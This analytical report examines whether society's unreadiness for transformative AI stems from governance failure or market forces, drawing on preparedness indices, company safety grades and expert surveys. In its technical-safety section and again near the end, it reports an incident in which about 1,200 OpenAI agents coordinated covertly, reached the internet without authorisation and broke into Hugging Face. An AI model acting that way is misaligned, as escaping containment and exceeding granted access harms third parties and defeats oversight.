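# Unprepared for Transformative AI: Governance Failure or Inevitable Result of the Market?

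## What would count as preparation, as failure and as inevitability?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky also gave three more concrete descriptions, and an AI system needs to fit only one of them to qualify. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to transform the world. It could do, for roughly what people cost, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or the AI could itself be the transformative technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. None of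 these requires "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, so "transformative AI" is the looser term.

According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use "transformative AI" to mean a change like the one electricity brought, and others mean something far more drastic. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the funder's definition misunderstood it. A government prepared for a change on the scale of electricity might not be prepared for one on the scale of the industrial revolution, especially if it came quickly.

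In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. People who build AI now talk about much shorter periods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if current trends hold for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, think this could squeeze years of progress into months. They conclude that "relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared", which leaves open whether anyone could have done better.

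### The actors

Frontier developers, often called labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They are private firms with an incentive to beat one another, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out, whatever their founding documents promise. In its charter, OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

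The US Commerce Department has a testing body, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. China's Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public. Some US states have their own laws. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

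METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator, tests what models can do and investigates what went wrong when they misbehave. Outside evaluators neither build models nor regulate them.

### What preparation would consist of

Preparation means plans, institutions, knowledge and legal powers that exist before anyone needs them. It comes in at least five kinds.

Technical safety is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and of containing them when they don't. For example, Chan and colleagues recommend running certain tests on computers with no connection to the outside world. An incident involving OpenAI supports this recommendation. The company set roughly 1,200 AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company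 that hosts AI models.

An emergency plan settles in advance who will do what. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A prepared government could say today who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and which law would let it order a shutdown. It wouldn't need to know how likely the event is. Mengesha and colleagues think preparing only for the disaster that seems most likely is a poor method anyway. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. In a small pilot, the team also rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI crises. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with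 no substitute for any of them. The ratings are few and are the team's own, but if the pattern holds, a country with most of a plan may be little better off than a country with none.

Economic policy covers people's livelihoods. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which would pay workers who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries.

Preparation also includes legal powers, such as the authority to block the release of a model that fails its safety tests. Amodei compares this to the US aviation regulator's authority over aircraft. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also favours approval before release, and identifies unsettled questions under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. Lawyers can't work through those questions in a week, but they can in a year when there is no crisis.

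International channels are the ways governments warn and consult one another, such as a standing arrangement to share news of serious AI incidents. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds the same few components in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity: a prior commitment to notify others, procedures that are compatible across organisations, and a regular place to meet. Those fields built trust over decades of practice.

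MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, partly accept the objection that we should wait for more capable AI to help us prepare. There is little point in searching by hand for drug candidates that an AI system will soon find faster. But some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them, and some opportunities close. Their best example is an agreement between the United States and China to share power and benefits, whichever of them reaches superintelligence first. While nobody knows who will win, each side may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it has no reason to sign.

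MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unnecessary, and they compare it to home insurance. That seems right for emergency plans and contact lines, but less obviously so for a testing rule that delays every release or for detailed regulations written early. Amodei says that when Anthropic fixed a rigid list of requirements in advance for its voluntary safety policy, items that mattered very little were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company chief has an interest in saying so, but Mengesha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the government side, that the ability to act is what keeps its value across many possible futures.

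### Why "the market produced it" does not settle the matter

A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, left to themselves, produce a worse result than society could have had with the same resources. One common cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts, as when a factory pollutes a river. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from AI. If a system lets someone make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim is harmed but the developer does not pay for the harm. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, the developer has less reason to spend money preventing them.

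The same holds for benefits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The supplier may spend too little on safety because others receive part of the benefit. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In this model, the effect of competition on safety depends on a firm's place in the supply chain and is not always negative.

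A collective-action problem is a situation in which each actor's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. Suppose three developers could each pay 10 for safety research that all three can use, and that each such payment is worth 6 to every one of them. If all pay, each spends 10 and gets back 18. But a developer deciding alone sees that its own payment returns it only 6, whatever the others do. So none of them pays, and each forgoes a gain of 8. Nobody in this story is stupid or wicked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as systematic underinvestment in safety, which can persist even when every party recognises the benefit of acting together. (Whether developers really face incentives of this shape, and how strongly, is what economists' models of racing try to work out.)

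Correcting market failures is one of the things governments are for, so a market failure alone does not show that unreadiness was inevitable. The UK government's official guidance on appraising policies and spending, *The Green Book* (2026), lists externalities and co-ordination failure among the standard reasons for government to intervene. In the example above, a law requiring all three developers to pay would leave each of them better off. A government that could bind all the developers may therefore have been able to prevent an outcome that none of them could have avoided alone.

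A market failure shows only that intervention may have been justified, because governments fail too. Bourne (2019), in an article for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, objects that people who spot a market failure tend to compare the real market with an ideal government that is fully informed, consistent and free of vested interests. Such governments rarely if ever exist. Even *The Green Book* concedes that public sector action is not always desirable. The fair comparison is between the market as it is and the intervention an actual government would have carried out.

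### A test for failure and a test for inevitability

Bovens and 't Hart (2016) argue in *Revisiting the study of policy failures* that there is no self-evident standard for policy failure, and that a policy's reputation can differ greatly from its results. When Australia subsidised home insulation during the 2008 financial crisis, four young installers died during about 200,000 installations, a better safety record than the industry average. But the deaths came within a few weeks of each other, and the programme came to be seen as a fiasco and the minister lost his job over it. Since outrage can be an unreliable guide, it helps to set the standard for failure before looking at the evidence.

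In the rest of this report, a governance failure requires that a particular actor had warning, had the means to act, and passed up a better feasible option.

Governments can have enough warning to act before a danger is proven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may act badly, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. If only proof counted as warning, nearly everyone would be excused, because proof of a new danger often arrives together with the harm. How much warning is enough also depends on the step being considered. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. That is plenty of warning to hire experts and build a testing centre, but arguably too little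 to write detailed safety rules.

An actor's means are its legal authority, money, staff and knowledge, including any it could have acquired in time. Lacking the power to block a release is a fair excuse for an agency, but not for the legislature that could have given it that power.

A better feasible choice is one that, given what people knew then, would probably have turned out better, even after counting its drawbacks and with Bourne's imperfect government carrying it out. It also has to work once others react to it. If one developer slows down and its rivals take its customers, slowing down may achieve nothing, and it is then hard to blame the developer for not doing so. The developer might still have failed in other ways, for example by lobbying against a rule that would have bound everyone. So the same outcome can be a government's failure without being a company's, or the reverse.

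A result is inevitable if no choice realistically open to the actors would have changed it. This definition depends heavily on which choices count as realistic. Almost any result would be inevitable if we excluded every choice that was politically awkward at the time, and almost none would be if we included every choice that was physically possible. A workable standard between these extremes is that an option was probably realistic if someone in a similar position has taken it, such as another government facing the same developers, another company under the same pressure, or the same government facing another dangerous technology.

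Under the two tests, an outcome can be neither inevitable nor a failure. Suppose a different choice would have prevented the harm, but there was no warning and so nobody had any reason to make it. The harm was then a misfortune. Showing that unreadiness was avoidable therefore does not by itself show that anyone is to blame.

### Four things that might be inevitable

People who call the present situation inevitable may mean any of four things: that someone will build transformative AI, that it will come this fast, that these particular organisations will build it, or that society will be this unready when it arrives.

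The case for inevitability is strongest for the claim that someone will build transformative AI. Developers in at least two rival powers are working at the frontier (in 2024, about 64% of notable models came from the United States and 24% from China), and if one stops, the others carry on. But MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, accept that progress could stall for technical reasons.

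Whether the speed of change was inevitable is a more open question. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to lower the peak rate of change. Governments could require safety tests before release. A country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to proceed more cautiously. Developers could also start the acceleration earlier, so that the same amount of change spreads over a longer period. They concede that testing rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise the rules would favour whichever country ignored them. Whether the pace was inevitable therefore depends a good deal on whether such an agreement was ever achievable.

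Cost limits who can build transformative AI. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the figure has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But high costs alone don't make private ownership necessary. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, and the US government ran both.

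Unreadiness is the claim least tied to the other three. Governments could set up a wage-insurance scheme, a shutdown law and a contact line between Washington and Beijing without slowing any developer down, so someone can think the race unstoppable and still hold that governments had years to write plans. Someone can also coherently hold that companies chose the pace but that, once they had, no legislature could have kept up, because major laws take years and models improve from month to month. Amodei leans towards this view of legislatures, comparing them to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a full day to say hello. But he goes on to ask for legislation in the same essay, which would make little sense if the lag were hopeless.

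### Leaving it to the market on purpose

Governments may also have considered the question and decided to leave it to the market. Amodei recalls that in the early years of commercial AI it was hard to convince most policymakers that "anything other than a laissez faire attitude made sense". But he heads a company that was lobbying them, and his account doesn't show how carefully they had thought about the question. The revocation of a 2023 US executive order is clearer evidence. The order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, within hours of taking office. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats the requirement as a casualty of political transition.

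A choice of this kind may be a failure, but it isn't an accident or a necessity, because somebody made it and the alternative existed and in this case was already in force. Bovens and 't Hart describe how most of the six countries in an earlier study of theirs deregulated finance in the 1980s and early 1990s and then suffered banking or currency crises. The governments intended the deregulation but not the crises. On the three-part test, a government that deliberately chose such a policy will find it hard to plead a lack of means, so the question becomes whether it had a better choice given what it knew. The policy's defenders can reply that regulators understood too little to regulate well, or that the benefits of fast progress outweighed the risk of meeting it unprepared. The second reply already accepts that society may be unready, so warnings about how unready it is won't answer it. Critics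 would have to show that the risk was too great, or that the same progress was possible with less risk.

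## How prepared are governments and companies?

Most of the laws and institutions that deal with advanced AI are less than four years old. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, describes many of them. China issued rules for generative AI services in 2023. It has since added rules for labelling AI-generated content, for chatbots that imitate people, and for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the parts on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. By the end of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems.

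Governments have also prepared together. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and testing bodies from several countries have since run joint tests. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI, and 29 countries agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Frontier developers made joint commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul about how they would assess their models and when they would hold one back. None of this existed in 2022, so governments and companies have made some preparations, but it is harder to establish how much of this would work in an emergency.

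### What countries have in place

A team led by two researchers in Beijing and one at Cambridge assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference. For each country, they searched public sources up to the end of August 2026 for evidence on 130 points, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They combined the points into 22 indicators under six headings and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. A country in either of the top two tiers on an indicator has what the team calls "relatively stable arrangements".

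| Dimension | A stronger indicator (share of countries with stable arrangements) | A weaker indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: about two-thirds | Laws, policies and ethical rules: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Controls on deployment: about one-fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent checks: more than 40% | Incident reporting: about one-quarter |
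| Monitoring, warning and response | Spotting and tracking risks: about two-thirds | Emergency response and review: about 40% |
| Accountability and ecosystem | Rules for AI agents: about one-third | Settling who is responsible for what: about one-quarter |
| Coordination and capacity building | Joining international bodies: more than half | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: under 30% |

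Of the six dimensions, institutions and organisation is the strongest, and technical safety, verification and accountability are the weakest. Countries have mostly written rules, set standards and joined international bodies. Far fewer can check what an AI system does or stop it. "Controls on deployment", for example, covers licensing a system before release and suspending one that turns out to be dangerous.

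The 13 high-income countries are better prepared overall than the other 11, with more safety research, more testing and more specialised bodies. The eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China and Brazil, do reasonably well on institutions and monitoring but poorly on accountability and coordination. The poorest group, made up of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, is about as prepared overall as the middle group. But income doesn't explain everything, and countries with similar overall preparedness often have quite different strengths.

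The team warns against reading the results as a ranking or extending them to other countries. It chose the 24 countries partly because they publish enough to assess, so their average is probably better than the world's. The assessment also excludes military AI. It covers China, and its contributors included employees of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as people from the British Standards Institution and several European universities. A more basic problem is that the average gives Ethiopia the same weight as the United States. The countries that host frontier developers matter much more for transformative AI than the rest, and the average can't show whether they are ready.

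### Plans for an emergency

The gap between monitoring AI risks and acting on them is widest in incident response. Around two-thirds of the countries assessed have stable arrangements for noticing risks, but only around 40% have them for responding to an incident, restoring systems and learning from what went wrong. To score incident response, the World Internet Conference team looked for emergency plans that cover AI, rules on how agencies coordinate, exercises with AI scenarios, and records of how governments handled real incidents.

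The team relied mainly on reports of regional cybersecurity drills for its information on exercises, such as those of APCERT, a network of computer emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific. These drills are useful because an AI emergency may well begin as a cyberattack. But a drill for network defenders may never cover difficult questions about a frontier model, such as which minister can order a developer to shut it down, or what happens if the developer is in another country.

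The team took its example of a multinational exercise that governments could copy from public health. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a simulated disease emergency in which countries practised sharing information, moving staff and coordinating across borders. As late as November 2026, the team was proposing fairly basic measures for AI: specialist contact points in each country, agreed criteria for escalating an incident, and deadlines for responding.

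Some governments may keep their emergency plans secret, so the true share with a plan could be higher than 40%. But if Mengesha and colleagues are right that some crises require nearly all of a country's capabilities at once, counting those capabilities separately can make the country look more prepared than it is. For example, detecting a runaway model within an hour helps little if the country has no one to contact about it.

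### Grades for frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. Seven outside experts volunteered as graders for the summer 2026 edition, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. The graders worked from 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies, with evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

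"Existential safety" is the area closest to preparation for transformative AI. It covers, roughly, whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got F. The graders acknowledged some real efforts, such as Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and OpenAI's call for new governance institutions, but judged them "entirely inadequate". The same three companies did much better on sharing information, with grades between B- and B+.

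Five of the companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. In these documents, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute says some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The four largest Western developers had also weakened earlier pledges to pause.

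In the previous edition, in December 2025, no company scored above D on existential safety, as The Independent reported, and Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai got F. Half a year later, two companies had risen by one step and those five had not moved. A one-step change is weak evidence, because a few hundredths of a point can change a grade. The seven graders' marks are averaged and the average is converted to a letter, so OpenAI's overall 2.28 is a C, while 2.3 would have been a C+. Overall grades mostly fell, with four companies going down and only Meta going up.

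There are good reasons to doubt the exact grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several graders share its worries. The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the graders disagreed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and three of the four failed overall, so their grades may partly reflect the lack of a response. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls.

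Mistral's argument is reasonable for everyday misuse but weaker for existential safety, since a developer that can't recall a model has a greater need for a plan before releasing it. Meta and Z.ai both answered the survey, so a failure to respond doesn't explain the F each received. Even if the panel graded a whole letter too harshly, the industry's best grade for existential safety would be C+, and six of the nine companies would still be in the D range.

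### What experts fear, and whom they hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how much harm the gaps could do, which the grades don't measure. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject spread 100 points across five levels of harm that could occur in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

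Two of the 24 risks correspond roughly to the two explanations of why society might be unready. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6% if everyone carries on as now. "Governance failure" means rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI. This definition is looser than the three-part test above because it doesn't require that anyone could have done better. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17% for the two risks, so the figure for governance failure is about 14%.

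These ratings don't establish that the experts blame the market more than governments. The gap is two or three points, while the uncertainty around the first figure alone runs from 12% to 21.6%. The two groups of raters also only partly overlapped, with 68 panelists claiming expertise in competitive dynamics and 155 in governance failure. Some of their comments suggest that the two risks can't be separated. One expert called governance failure a direct cause of racing, and another thought racing leads companies to lobby for weaker rules.

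The experts also considered a world in which governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. If the experts are right, affordable measures would remove more than half of the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can do anything about the race. But Saeri and colleagues described those steps very briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. High estimates also have more room to fall than low ones, which may partly explain the size of the drop.

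The panel was much clearer about responsibility. It gave developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. It rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, but only minimally or moderately responsible. That pattern is normal in aviation or medicine, where passengers and patients bear the harm and engineers and regulators are supposed to prevent it. Saeri and colleagues say AI lacks most of what makes that arrangement work elsewhere, such as mandatory standards and liability. They also worry that competition could weaken both responsible groups together, by discouraging developers from taking care and leading them to press governments for softer rules.

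The percentages deserve considerable scepticism. The panellists specialise in AI risk, and people who choose that field, or volunteer for such a survey, may be more worried than others. Domain experts also tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. Estimates from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although the tournaments used a far higher threshold, in one case 800 million deaths. The survey's $100 billion threshold is also a problem. One panellist observed that it would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, even if most people were flourishing.

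Still, the threshold for action is usually well below these figures. Under many frameworks that authorities use for other hazards, including those of US agencies for dams, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. The experts gave at least that probability to 18 of the 24 risks. Even if their estimates for the worst risks were several times too high, they would still be a serious argument for preparing.

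### What the largest companies admit to

Transformative AI would arrive largely through ordinary companies such as banks, hospitals and retailers. In the United States, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge the risks that the Delphi panel had rated. The sample was the 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model sorted the relevant passages by risk, and people checked each classification.

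Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimates that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none, plus or minus eight points. Companies that did acknowledge risks mostly named familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities, which the experts had rated among the most severe. Companies in sectors vulnerable to a risk were somewhat more likely to mention it, but most did not, even in sectors the experts called extremely vulnerable.

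Although the experts assign a lot of responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, only 15% of those in the sample acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against its users' or designers' goals, while 85% acknowledged discrimination. The sample includes only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which both discuss misalignment at length. The finding is therefore better evidence about the wider corporate world than about frontier AI developers.

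The study also records what companies write about risks, which may differ from what they do. A company can manage a risk without mentioning it, perhaps to avoid alarming investors, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. The team invited 173 companies to correct errors or add documents, and only 16 replied. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both this study and the Delphi study and reviewed their design. Some of the organisations that fund the team's wider work are also in the sample, although the team says that none of them influenced the results.

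### What published documents can show

Apart from the Delphi study, all of these measurements rest mainly on published material, so their reliability depends on what they measure. Some kinds of preparation have to be public to work. A legislature can't secretly give an agency the power to suspend a model, and companies can't obey an incident-reporting duty they have never heard of. If researchers search carefully for such a law and don't find it, it probably doesn't exist. The findings of weak preparation in incident reporting and deployment controls are therefore fairly reliable.

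Other kinds can exist in private. A government may have a classified emergency plan, and a developer may have good reasons not to publish the details of how it would contain a dangerous model. Here a low score means only that outsiders can't find evidence. (A developer with an excellent plan would presumably like some credit for it, so its silence is still a little informative.)

Documents can also make an organisation look more prepared than it is, as Britain's influenza plans did before COVID-19. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. When an index records that a framework names a person who may stop a release, readers still don't know whether that person would do so the week before a competitor's launch. Exercises and real incidents are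 better tests, but there are few public records of either.

The people behind these four sources also overlap, so their agreement that preparation is thin is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. Yi Zeng, one of the seven graders of the AI Safety Index, co-led the 24-country assessment, and his Cambridge co-lead co-authored the Delphi study. The same core team ran both the Delphi study and the study of large companies.

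Measuring what companies do can change their behavior. When Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite in the study of large companies. The AI Safety Index may be having a similar, smaller effect. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), written for the institute, reports that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. But emissions can be checked, whereas a company can improve its score for a safety framework by writing a better framework. Until outsiders can verify what happens inside the company, they will struggle to tell whether its safety has improved too.

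## Is anyone steering AI development?

In September 2026 The New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts about how governments were coping with AI. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, said "there are no adults in this room". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, reports the newspaper's conclusion that AI has opened one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and policymaking, and that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI largely police themselves.

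The remark could mean that the people in charge are behaving badly, or that nobody is in charge. The second reading matters more for deciding whether the lack of preparation was inevitable. Governments can write emergency plans without controlling how fast AI advances, but they can't know how much time they have to write them.

### The argument that nobody is

The argument goes roughly like this:

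1. A frontier developer controls how fast it works, but not how fast its rivals work.
2. A government can make rules for its own territory, but not for anyone else's.
3. The overall pace of AI depends on all these companies and governments together.
4. No organisation has authority over all of them, and they have no agreement about the pace.
5. So nobody controls the overall pace.

The conclusion follows, but two of the premises need qualifying. Governments do have some influence abroad. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) that these controls have slowed foreign developers. The fourth premise is true, but fewer parties would have to agree than it suggests. Since most notable models come from the United States and China, a deal between their governments would cover most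 of the frontier. "Nobody" partly means two governments that haven't agreed. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, write in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that this is because each government fears the other gaining an edge more than it fears anything the technology itself might do.

### Different accounts of what is missing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the argument to any dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided one so far by luck rather than by being careful.

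He argues that such a technology would be so dangerous because we live in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world also can't reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake. Finally, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

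For frontier AI, the lack of global coordination and ordinary self-interest matter most. Bostrom uses an altered history of the Manhattan Project to show how they combine. In his scenario, physicists find a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they need ten more years of study to be sure. The project's leaders would presumably want humanity to wait, but they might test the bomb anyway for fear that Germany wouldn't wait. Bostrom would call the resulting disaster bad luck if well-coordinated leaders would have taken the same gamble, and a coordination failure if they wouldn't have. So one way to test whether the argument applies to AI is to ask whether developers would choose today's pace if they could choose it together.

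Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* blames competition itself. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules or fails to enforce them. Every citizen hates this, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. Similarly, if companies can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, those that refuse lose out. Eventually they have all sacrificed it and none is ahead. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when being 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. This is a fair objection for many markets, where a few scrupulous firms can survive, but it is weaker if one reckless developer is enough to set the pace for the rest.

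Bremmer and Suleyman, by contrast, think somebody is steering. They describe a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. Outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and how. Bremmer and Suleyman expected these companies to largely determine AI's course for at least a few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. On GZERO Media, Bremmer added that the companies have little incentive to regulate themselves. On this account, the problem is that the people steering AI answer to shareholders rather than voters.

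There may also be no known destination to steer AI towards. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, an essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, contrasts AI with the internet. A US defence agency set the early internet's research agenda, federal agencies defined its protocols and universities built much of it, so the state kept some influence after private firms arrived. Private firms built AI's foundations, and nearly 90% of notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Even these firms scale up their models first and then find out what the models can do. Governments could build institutions around the recognisable endpoints of nuclear power and aerospace, but AI's endpoint depends on choices nobody has made yet.

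Kim's own best example suggests that governments can regulate a technology without knowing where it will lead. When genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to show that a product was safe, but they didn't try to control the research. Kim proposes similar conditions for AI in public services and critical infrastructure. These would deal with many of the dangers of using AI, but they would do less about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

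### What the employees of frontier developers asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison counted 1,324 by the start of August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, four of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

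The signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They write that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools.

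The signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they want the option to exist in case they need it later. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The statement doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it. That vagueness probably made it easier to sign, and it means the signatures show agreement about the problem more than about any solution.

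Some of the personal comments go much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no single actor is willing to leave. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

Huxiu's *More Than 1,100 Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Brake on AI* (2026), a Chinese-language report, breaks down the first 1,134 signatures by company. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, about a quarter of its staff, 331 from OpenAI, 192 from Google and 63 from Meta. About 267 people withheld their names from the public list, although the organisers had checked where they worked. The numbers don't show what most employees think, because staff who didn't sign may have disagreed or may just have been busy or cautious.

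Zuckerberg was the most prominent dissenter. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), published in The Wall Street Journal the same day, he objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Zhao, his chief scientist, had just signed the statement. Huxiu also reports that an unnamed think-tank scholar found it intolerable to ask a government to impose global limits on an entire industry. A commenter on the forum Hacker News suspected that the leading companies wanted to change the rules because open models were catching up.

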